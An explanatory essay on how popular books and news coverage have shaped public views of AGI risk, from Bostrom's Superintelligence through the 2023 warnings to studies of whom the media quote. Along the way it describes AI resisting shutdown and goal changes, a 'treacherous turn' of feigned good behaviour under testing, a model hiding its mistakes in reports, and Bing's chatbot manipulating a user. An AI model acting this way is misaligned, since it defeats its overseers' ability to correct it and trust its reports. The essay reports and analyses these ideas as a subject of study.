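# How popular books and journalism shape public understanding of AGI risk

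## AGI risk, and how books and news reach the public

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The founders of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, set out to build it, and several rivals are working toward something similar. AGI risk refers to the dangers that people attribute to building it, from machines escaping human control to companies or governments gaining too much power from them.

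Few people read technical papers on AGI risk. Most know the subject from news stories and from a small number of books they have encountered second-hand, through an interview, a review or a podcast. Public beliefs about AGI therefore depend partly on what those books and stories contain, and partly on which parts people repeat.

### What people mean by AGI risk

Definitions of AGI vary, so two people can agree about what today's systems do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) describes AGI as AI that can match or beat human performance "across nearly all tasks", which is a higher standard than matching humans at most intellectual work. A system that writes software and proves theorems but cannot run a kitchen might meet the lower standard but not Morris's.

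Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many of the most alarming arguments concern superintelligence, with AGI as a step on the way. AGI could lead to superintelligence because if AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build a better successor, which can then help build an even better one. Morris notes that the leading laboratories are openly pursuing this strategy, known as recursive self-improvement.

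An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Morris uses the term only for extinction. If everyone were alive and well fed, but AI systems made every important decision and nobody could ever take that power back, that would be an existential catastrophe under the wider definition but not under hers. A pollster who asks only about extinction will miss people who fear this outcome.

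The danger most closely tied to AGI is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. A second danger is misuse, in which the system obeys a user who wants to design a weapon or commit a serious cybercrime. A third is concentrated power. Even without committing a crime, a company or government with much better AI than anyone else could become too rich or too well armed for voters, courts and competitors to restrain.

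Job loss is a more familiar worry, and it can happen even if people keep control of AI. Present harms are those AI already causes or makes worse, such as biased decisions about whom to hire or where to send the police. It matters which risk a writer means, because the remedies can conflict. For example, letting only a few trusted groups control powerful models may reduce misuse but concentrate power further.

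Some scholars think loss of control gets too much attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk in *AI going rogue?* They found many bold claims with little support and a habit of describing AI in human terms. They found much less about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Critics they cite argue that the debate draws money and regulators' time away from dealing with monopolies, society's dependence on privately owned systems, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

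This argument has some merit. People usually estimate a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate that probability. But weak papers about a danger do not show that the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, so their review cannot cover arguments based on later progress. Whether worry about one danger crowds out worry about another can be tested, and should not be assumed either way.

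In the same review, Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier survey of the field by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who observed that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate. The argument over AGI risk has often taken place in popular books, whereas in many other fields such books simplify work that specialists have already debated in journals.

### How coverage affects opinion

Researchers who study the media have names for several ways in which a story can affect its audience without telling anyone what to think.

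Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people think are important. If a local television station leads with burglaries every night for a month, more of its viewers will name crime as the town's worst problem, even if burglaries have not increased. Their views on what to do about burglary may not change at all.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, judgements and remedies stand out more than others. When a city closes a street to cars, one newspaper might interview shopkeepers who have lost customers, while another interviews parents whose children can now walk to school. Both reports may be accurate, but their readers will tend to disagree about whether the closure was a mistake.

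*Episodic* framing presents an issue through particular people and events, such as one family's eviction, while *thematic* framing presents it through general conditions and trends, such as ten years of rising rents and slow building. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who tested the difference in experiments with television news, argued that the choice of framing affects whom viewers hold responsible.

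*AI as We Describe It* (2025) summarises earlier research on the effects of media coverage of new technologies. Coverage can influence which regulatory questions seem urgent, and it can emphasise or downplay who is responsible for a technology's harms. Some of that research suggests that public attitudes "mirror the news media's stance". But editors also choose stories that suit what their readers already believe, so a match between coverage and opinion does not by itself show which came first.

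Books mostly reach people indirectly, through what sociologists call two-step flow, in which a few people read or watch something and many others hear about it from them. Much is lost in the retelling. If one person in an office reads a diet book, several colleagues may give up bread without reading it themselves. They probably know the title and the rule about bread, but not the chapter in which the author admits that the evidence is mixed. A book about AGI can lose its caveats in the same way, and those may be the most important thing in it.

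### How many people read, and where they hear about AI

Bishop (2026), in *Americans still opt for print books over digital or audio versions*, reported that 75% of US adults had read at least part of a book in the previous year. YouGov reported a lower figure, 59%, in *Most Americans didn't read many books in 2025*. Part of the gap may come from the first survey counting books that people had not finished. YouGov also found that the median American read two books in 2025, and that 19% of adults accounted for 82% of all the books read.

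Very little of that reading can have been about AI. Fiction is more popular than nonfiction, according to CBS News' *A third of Americans say they're reading fewer books*, a report on a June 2026 poll. The closest figures for serious nonfiction are from YouGov, which found that 30% of those who read any book in 2025 read a history and 27% read a biography or memoir, or roughly 18% and 16% of all adults. Those are two of the most popular genres in the country, and a book about machine intelligence is likely to reach a far smaller share.

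The people who read such books are unlikely to be typical. Bishop found that 88% of college graduates had read a book in the past year, compared with 60% of people with a high school education or less. YouGov found that people who follow public affairs closely also read more. A small readership of this kind can still have a large influence, since it probably includes many of the people who write articles, advise politicians and get asked by friends for their opinion.

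Book recommendations are an example of two-step flow. In the CBS News poll, most readers relied at least somewhat on other people's suggestions, especially those of friends and family. Older readers also turned to book reviews, while readers under 30 were far more likely than older readers to consult social media and influencers. Formal discussion is less common. Bishop reported that only 7% of adults had taken part in a book club in the past year.

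Few surveys have measured where people hear about AI specifically. Northeastern University (2023) asked 1,001 Americans, who could choose several answers. Social networks came first at 52%, then television and radio at 51% and video platforms at 46%. Fewer chose friends and family (35%), newspapers and magazines (29%) or podcasts (19%). Books were not an option, so their direct reach is unknown. The categories also overlap, because a newspaper article found on Facebook could count under either heading, and the survey is three years old.

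More recent figures cover news in general, and they vary widely with the question asked. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans which news source they prefer, television led with 34%, followed by news websites and apps with 21% and social media with 14%. When Gallup asked how people had got their news in the past seven days, social media came first with 54%. Chatbots are still a minor source. In the same Gallup polling, from May 2026, 57% of adults did not use AI for news at all, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

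People's memories of what they read are unreliable, so records of the pages they open are useful. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) uses such records from 900 US adults, covering about 2.5 million page visits in March 2025. That month, 52% of them opened a news page that mentioned AI, but only 8% opened one that discussed it in any depth. The typical mention was something like an AI company's name in a story about the stock market.

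The records leave out apps, television and social media feeds, and a count made now might well be higher. Even so, they suggest that people usually see AI news only briefly, so a headline or a book's title may be most of the argument they ever see.

### The same event, told two ways

Many accounts of AI companies explain events either by the character, motives and rivalries of company leaders (a founder-centred narrative) or by laws, regulators, courts, incentives and public decisions (a policy-centred narrative).

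A company called Tarn plans to release a new model in March. Two weeks before the launch, its testers find that the model sometimes hides its own mistakes when it reports on finished work. The chief scientist wants to wait, but the chief executive wants to go ahead because a competitor is about to launch. No law requires the tests, and Tarn has given an outside evaluator only five days with the model. After a week of heated argument, the company postpones the release until June.

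A journalist who tells this story as a quarrel might open with the chief scientist walking out of a meeting. The article might add that he and the chief executive were once close friends, that the chief executive hates to lose, and that the scientist has threatened to resign before. In this version, the chief executive's ambition caused the trouble, and he is to blame. The natural remedy is to change who is in charge, so the board should stand up to him or replace him, and perhaps promote the scientist.

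Another journalist with the same notes might open with the five days. Tarn wrote its own testing policy, can change it at any time, and does not have to show anyone the results. Its competitor works under the same conditions. In this version, the cause is a race without binding rules, and the culprit, if there is one, is the legislature that left testing voluntary. The remedy is a law that sets a minimum period for outside tests and requires companies to report what the testers find. The June date, which was a victory for the scientist in the version about the quarrel, is now a stroke of luck, since nothing obliged Tarn to wait.

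Both journalists' accounts are accurate, but each leaves out part of the problem. If the chief executive resigns, even an honest successor will face the same competitor and the same pressure to launch, and will still be free to cut the tests short. If the law passes, it will still depend on honest people, because a chief executive who is willing to conceal bad results will conceal them from the regulator too.

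This distinction overlaps with, but differs from, the one between episodic and thematic framing. A report on a single lawsuit is episodic but policy-centred, while a study of how ambition has driven a generation of technology founders is thematic but founder-centred. The quarrel is probably the easier of the two Tarn stories to repeat to a friend, which would give it an advantage in two-step flow whatever its merits as an explanation.

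### Four attitudes to AI

How a story assigns blame is separate from how dangerous or powerful it makes AI look. Morris's VET framework is useful for describing the latter. It sorts public talk about AI along three dimensions, whose initials form its name.

*Valence* is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is. It covers AI's effects, any motives the speaker ascribes to AI, and feelings about things that people associate with it, such as capitalism or the technology industry. *Effectiveness* is how well the speaker thinks AI works, including how often it makes mistakes and how it compares with humans. *Trajectory* is how fast the speaker expects technical progress, adoption and impact to be, which can differ. For example, AI may find a promising drug in a week, but patients will still wait years for the trials.

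Combinations of these give four common stances in the United States, all of which Morris considers exaggerated in some respect.

| Stance | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Morris's examples of Hype include essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who predict that AI will cure diseases and bring general abundance. She answers that technology often spreads more slowly than its makers expect, as self-driving cars did. Her main example of Doom is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Morris thinks such writing leads people to overestimate very unlikely events. She adds that it may make them trust AI too much, because it presents AI as enormously capable.

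Morris's example of Denial is *The AI Con*, in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the term "artificial intelligence" as misleading. She answers the claim that AI does not work by citing its successes in programming, its discovery of security flaws that human experts had missed, and its solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics. She uses some of the same evidence against Normalcy, the view that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy. Morris worries that people who accept the comparison will prepare too late. She also suspects that Normalcy gets less coverage than its rivals because the media reward extreme and negative claims.

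Most people would not choose the labels "Doom" or "Denial" for their own opinions, and calling a view exaggerated assumes that one already knows roughly what the truth is. Morris calls the extinction scenarios extremely improbable without arguing for a figure, yet she also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or even 50%. If Hinton is anywhere near right, the people in her Doom category are not exaggerating by much.

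Morris is also a little quick to apply the label Denial. She sees a conflict between saying that AI works badly and saying that it is dangerous, but a hiring tool can do harm because it works badly, if employers trust it anyway. Someone who makes this argument is saying that the danger has been misdescribed, and a reader who files it under Denial may think they are saying there is no danger.

The dimensions are safer to use than the labels because they let a reader check separately how good, how capable and how fast a book or article's author thinks AI is. They do not show who is to blame, though. Someone who fears a machine that nobody can switch off and someone who fears a president who controls the only such machine would both be in the Doom row, even though they would want very different laws.

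## From Bostrom's Superintelligence to the warnings of 2023

The fear of a machine that nobody can switch off is older than computers, but a philosophy book helped bring it to the front pages. Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Less than nine years later, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning about human extinction.

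### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do, because people are cleverer. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) argues that people would be in the gorillas' position if machines became much cleverer than them. Bostrom thought this could happen suddenly, because of the recursive self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.

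Bostrom observed that forecasters had been placing human-level AI about twenty years away since the 1940s. Asked about timing in Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview to promote the book, he answered "Nobody knows". He added that the median expert in a survey he had helped run saw an even chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century.

Bostrom's explanation of why a very clever machine would be dangerous rests on two claims, which he had set out two years before the book. One, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach.

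Many people find this hard to accept. In a comment under the interview on Oxford University Press's website, one reader objected that making paperclips "is not even a remotely intelligent goal", and that a superintelligent being would see the beauty in all living things. Bostrom had already replied to a more careful version of this objection. He argued that even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them.

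That reply shows that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but not that one is likely. Bostrom's reason for thinking one likely was that a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human values. This reason looks weaker now that companies train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, though a system can learn a lot about what people value without sharing those values.

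The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals will have reason to take many of the same steps. A machine designed to count grains of sand has reason to prevent people from switching it off or giving it a new goal, because either would stop the counting. It also has reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would help it count faster. The same reasoning applies to a machine designed to cure cancer. Either machine would need only competence to act this way, not anger or a survival instinct. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

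If both claims are right, people have to work out how to control the machine before they switch it on. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a 2014 review, explained this part of the book well. A running AI would resist changes to its goals, so its makers would get only one chance to choose them. They could try to confine it, for example by cutting it off from the outside world and only letting it answer questions, but Bostrom expected that it would eventually talk its keepers into letting it out. Or they could try to give it safe goals, but these are hard to word. An AI whose goal was to maximise human pleasure might fill vats with brain circuits and dose them with drugs forever. Bostrom thought it more promising to have the AI work out what its makers would have wished for after long and careful thought.

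Testing the machine first would not show whether it is safe, because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well for as long as people could still shut it down, so its test results would look just like those of an AI with the right goals. In an extract from the book, Manchester University's *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines people overlooking this danger after years in which driverless cars get smarter and crash less, which leads everyone to conclude that smarter AI is safer AI.

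This is the most unsettling idea in the book and the one that most invites suspicion, because it means that good behaviour can never be strong evidence of safety. Wilson (2017), reviewing the book for the journal *Information Research*, complained that Bostrom tends to draw consequences from assumptions "that have little evidence at their base". That was fair in 2014, when no system was capable enough to test the assumptions on.

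### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known illustration is older than *Superintelligence*. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists ways artificial minds might differ from human ones, and includes the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

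In the summer of 2014 Bostrom explained the reasoning to journalists. The machine would be better off without people, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles asked him why people couldn't tell the machine to make only 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom said it would then try to maximise the probability that it had made exactly the right number. It could always count them again, perhaps with a counting device the size of a planet, and it would still have a reason to get rid of anyone who might interrupt.

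*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reported that Bostrom devised the paperclip example to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence, since they tend to think of it as a person or a film villain. Paperclips are useful here because they are so dull. Wanting to make them doesn't imply hatred of humanity, so the listener has to find another reason why everyone is dead, which is the combination of great ability and a goal that leaves people out. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made the same point with builders who destroy an ant colony though they have nothing against ants.

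People who hear the paperclip example without the explanation can easily mistake it for a silly forecast. The example is also limited because it assumes a machine with a single goal and no sense of when it has done enough, whereas training gives a modern chatbot a mix of tendencies that its makers only partly understand. Such a mix may not be any safer, but the paperclip example doesn't help people predict what it would lead to.

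### What survived Elon Musk's tweet

On August 3, 2014, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter. He wrote that people should be "super careful" with AI because it was potentially "more dangerous than nukes." Thousands of people shared or liked the post, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. The book went on sale in the United States a month later, so many Americans heard Musk's opinion of it before they could buy it.

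News coverage focused on Musk. The Christian Science Monitor spent one sentence on Bostrom's argument that machines much smarter than people might come to dominate them, and then considered whether such a prominent entrepreneur might be right about a future like *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. East Idaho News wrote in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) that "when Elon Musk talks about the future, the world listens", and mentioned that he had enjoyed *Guardians of the Galaxy*.

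News coverage brought in robots almost at once, although Musk had not mentioned them. Pasick's (2014) article ran under the headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* and opened by comparing Musk to the comic-book hero Tony Stark facing a new villain. In *Elon Musk*, International Business Times wrote that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising".

Bostrom told Oxford University Press that his concern had nothing in particular to do with robotics, because the danger lies in a machine's mind rather than its body. He blamed misconceptions about the risk on what he calls good-story bias. Novels and films need human heroes, a series of obstacles and an enemy with a fatal flaw, so they only explore futures that would be entertaining. He thought a less entertaining future was far more likely, in which nothing unusual happens until suddenly everyone is dead.

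The tweet's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons reflected how much Bostrom thought was at stake, but it left out his reasons. A warhead has no goals and does nothing to stop people from dismantling it. Someone who knew only the tweet would have learned that AI was very dangerous, but not why Bostrom expected it to be hard to control.

The proposed remedy changed as well. Bostrom told Miles that a sane world would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely, but that "we do not have the ability to pause". He wanted more research, and thought maybe six people in the world were working full-time on the control problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that by October Musk was calling for governments to regulate AI, and saying that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible.

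Longer articles conveyed Bostrom's argument better. Miles's article had a doom-laden headline, but she printed his reasoning at length and pressed him on it. Reason's reviewer covered the methods of control in detail and doubted that rival countries would ever agree to develop superintelligence for the common good. Readers of either piece would have learned most of the argument. Wilson, who found the book difficult, even suggested that casual readers might do better to read a few reviews instead.

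The most important readers of *Superintelligence* included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who both recommended it in 2015. Altman founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett writes that after the book's success, public debate about how humanity might destroy itself increasingly extended beyond nuclear war and ecological collapse to AI. That may give one book too much credit, since AI was also improving quickly in those years.

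### Five stories from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people used a capable AI for the first time. Between February and May 2023, five stories spread the idea of dangerous AI much further than Musk's tweet had.

In February, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation with the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to break its rules, declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose said he had deliberately pushed it towards strange subjects and knew it was not conscious, but he worried that such systems would learn to manipulate people. The newspaper put the column on its front page. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read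 stories in the paper's history.

Roose's article appealed to readers partly because they could read the transcript and judge for themselves. It showed that one of the world's largest companies had released a system without knowing how it would behave. Sydney was not superintelligent, and its behavior was nothing like the treacherous turn Bostrom described, since it misbehaved openly and Microsoft restricted it within days.

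In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. The letter made news because it made a specific demand and had famous signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in the field. Nine years earlier, Bostrom had called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle" because he expected that nobody would stop. No leading laboratory announced a pause after the letter, and Musk started a competitor to OpenAI that year.

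In Britain, the *Daily Mail* drew on the letter for a long article, which Horváthová (2025) examined closely in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on press coverage of AI and extinction. The article asked whether we are "creating a monster that will enslave rather than serve us". It also used the paperclips, which Bostrom had meant as a correction to the monster story, as an example of how AI might harm people.

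A week after the date on the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he had not signed it because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. He had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, and Bostrom had drawn on his work. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The airstrike proposal drew the most attention. The day after the article appeared, a Fox News reporter quoted his prediction at a White House briefing. He and Nate Soares later expanded the argument into a book.

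On May 1, 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, 75, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton had helped to invent the methods behind systems like ChatGPT. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He was also worried about AI producing false images and text, and about its effect on jobs. The story of an inventor who regrets his invention had obvious appeal. It was also easy to read as a quarrel with an employer, though Hinton wrote the same day that he had not left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

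On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It made news around the world because people who run companies rarely warn that their own product might kill everyone. The statement was kept short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it, but it therefore contained no explanation of how extinction might happen and no proposal for preventing it.

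Journalists had to fill in what the statement left out. One of the articles Horváthová analysed, from the *Independent*, had the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The signatories had listed both dangers as priorities, but had not said that they were equally likely.

### Was it a panic?

Freethink published the complaint in full, by a writer who has studied technology coverage for two decades. The writer says the media were "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023 and rarely told readers where the scenarios came from. A few very rich donors provided much of the money for work on extinction risk, and much of the thinking came from two overlapping movements: rationalism, which aims to improve how people reason, and effective altruism, which aims to do the most good with charitable money. The writer wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas lie behind it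 and who pays for it.

Some evidence supports the charge of sensationalism. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023. Horváthová reports that they classed 248 of them, or 37%, as warnings of "impending danger". Only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses, according to Freethink. Readers seem to have encouraged this. A *Guardian* journalist said that an article on the worst AI could do had drawn five times as many readers as a companion article on the best it could do, though the evidence is a tweet that has since disappeared.

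But headlines about danger are not always about extinction, and Horváthová's own count suggests that extinction got much less coverage than "flooded" implies. She searched a large newspaper database for British articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release and found 196 that actually mentioned AI as a threat to humanity, even though her definition was broad enough to include autonomous weapons. They came from 33 newspapers, an average of about one article per newspaper per month. Most of the articles only touched on the threat, and relatively few made it their main subject.

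The count misses anything the database did not index, and it stops on the day of the extinction statement, just before *Time* ran a cover with the words "The End of Humanity". Still, Horváthová says she took up the subject because the press seemed preoccupied with distant apocalypses, so she had no motive to find that most articles mentioned them only in passing. She also chose five articles for close study to show the range of coverage. One, in the *Guardian*, called talk of extinction silly and a distraction, and suggested that it served as advertising for AI companies.

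The complaint about missing context is stronger. Horváthová found that the *Independent* quoted leading figures in the industry without questioning their intentions. Readers ought to know who funds a campaign, but that applies to optimists too, and AI companies have far more money than the nonprofits that worry about them. A warning also doesn't become false because a rich man paid for it. The Freethink writer lists airstrikes on data centres alongside talk of burning down laboratories and shooting developers. Yudkowsky's proposal was frightening, but it was for governments to enforce a ban, and a writer who asks for more context should have said so.

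### Or were journalists too slow?

Shakeel Hashim makes the opposite complaint in *The media reckons with AGI*. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was warming the planet. Hashim argues that journalists then gave equal time to both sides for decades, so the public took the problem less seriously than it deserved. At the end of 2024, he feared that journalists were making the same mistake with AGI, which most of them dismissed as a marketing stunt. Hashim works for Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, so he has an interest in there being more of it.

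Reporters wrote about *Superintelligence* within days of Musk's tweet, and about the 2023 warnings within hours. The comparison between AI risk and climate change has a weakness that Bostrom pointed out to Miles in 2014. He said global warming is more straightforward because it involves a physical principle and a rising temperature that people can measure. Giving both sides equal time is a mistake when the evidence overwhelmingly favors one, but eminent scientists disagreed about extinction from AI in 2023, and a reporter who left out the doubters would have misled readers.

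Hashim's practical requests do not depend on a consensus, however. He asks newsrooms to treat AGI as a real possibility, and to look into how armies and police forces might use it, what it would do to inequality and whether governments are prepared. AI has improved enormously since he wrote, so these requests look sensible, but they are also where press coverage has been weakest. In the British articles that Horváthová studied closely, someone important would usually mention extinction, and the reporter would move on without asking how it would happen.

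## News coverage: whom it quotes and what lessons it draws

Horváthová's close reading of five articles shows how a reporter can mishandle a claim about extinction, but not how often this happens. Researchers measure frequency with content analysis, in which people or software check hundreds or thousands of articles for the same features and count the results. Some of these counts suggest that technology companies lead the coverage of AI, while others suggest that the coverage is full of warnings.

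### Who gets quoted

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, these ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and most of them were chief executives or other senior managers.

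Nielsen recalls in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that, four years before ChatGPT, his team found news articles already preparing readers for a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve almost any problem. The articles often ignored existing debates about AI's effects and tended to treat AI as a private commercial matter, which left little for governments to do.

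A professor quoted in the news may not be independent of industry. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* searched decades of news for the names of the 150 most-cited academic specialists in AI in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the specialists received none. The 16% of specialists with industry affiliations received 64.8% of the mentions but 18.3% of the academic citations.

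Journalists gave the researchers mundane reasons for this. They are short of time, so they go back to people who speak well and reply quickly. Some also reuse quotes from press releases or other newspapers. Companies also like to hire academics who are already well known, so fame may lead to an industry job as well as the other way round.

A more recent count covers the people the *New York Times* quoted or mentioned on AI from January to March 2024. Barakat (2024) reported the results in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* for the New Protagonist Network, which studies the technology industry's influence on the news. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned. Only 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organisations, such as campaign groups and charities.

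These percentages are hard to judge, because Barakat does not say how many articles the sample contained, and a story about a product launch can hardly avoid quoting the company. The examples are more persuasive. The newspaper called people from industry "AI experts" but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". One article reported that "civil society groups and academics" were worried about jobs, disinformation and elections, without naming any. Barakat also found stories with heroes and villains, such as Anthropic against OpenAI. A founder-centred narrative is the easiest kind to write when nearly everyone a reporter talks to works for one of the companies.

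Articles that cite different kinds of people also differ in tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whom each article cited and whether it emphasized AI's drawbacks or its benefits more. An article that cited several kinds of people appears in several rows.

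| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business people | 155 | 30.3% | 51.0% |
| Experts who do not work for a company | 134 | 34.3% | 43.3% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 56.3% | 31.3% |
| Politicians and officials | 35 | 62.9% | 14.3% |
| Activists | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The contrast was sharper when Vicsek and colleagues looked at whether the people cited had a stake in the particular product or system under discussion. They found that 71% of articles citing only people with a stake mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of articles citing nobody with a stake.

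This does not prove that the sources set the tone. An editor who wants a cheerful article about a new gadget will send the reporter to the people who make it. Reporters can also disagree with everyone they quote. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Very little of this coverage was about AGI risk. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" rarely appeared, usually when someone was criticising the ideas as unrealistic. The most common complaint about AI, made in 53% of the articles, was that it did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses.

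### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the last of those articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before the release with the six months after it. The study covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most-visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the release to 842 after it.

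Software then labelled the sentences about AI according to what they described, such as a warning, a crime or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that increase may have come from articles containing more sentences about AI, since each sentence is another chance for a word like "risk" to appear. But danger-related labels also rose as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

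AI's role in the danger changed more. Two people read 400 of the sentences with danger labels, half from before the release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI was helping to prevent some harm, or its role was unclear or balanced.

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of this increase to specific worries, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of vague threats from AI in general also became about twice as common, and made up nearly 30% of the later sentences. A reader who sees "the dangers of AI" without explanation could take it to mean anything from fake photographs to the end of the world.

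ChatGPT may not account for all of the new warnings. The second six months included the letter calling for a pause and Hinton's departure from Google, and ended the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Some of the new warnings were therefore reports of what prominent people had said about AI, rather than reporters' own reactions to a chatbot.

Other researchers have found newspapers more critical than their reputation suggests. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes how João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over AI, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit concluded that "hype" was the wrong word for this coverage.

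They did find that the newspapers presented AI as inevitable and only its effects as undecided. Magalhães argues that this portrayal served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist AI. The criticism applies to AGI too, because a reader who believes that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does has no reason to think about whether companies should build it, and will tend to regard a proposed ban as naive.

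Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, was harsher about the Brazilian press than Magalhães and Smit, who read one of the same newspapers. He analysed 104 articles from *Folha* and its rival *O Globo* and called the coverage superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. Both assessments could be right, since a newspaper can report that a government and a company are fighting over AI without explaining what either wants. This research also has no standard definition of "critical".

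### The moral of the story

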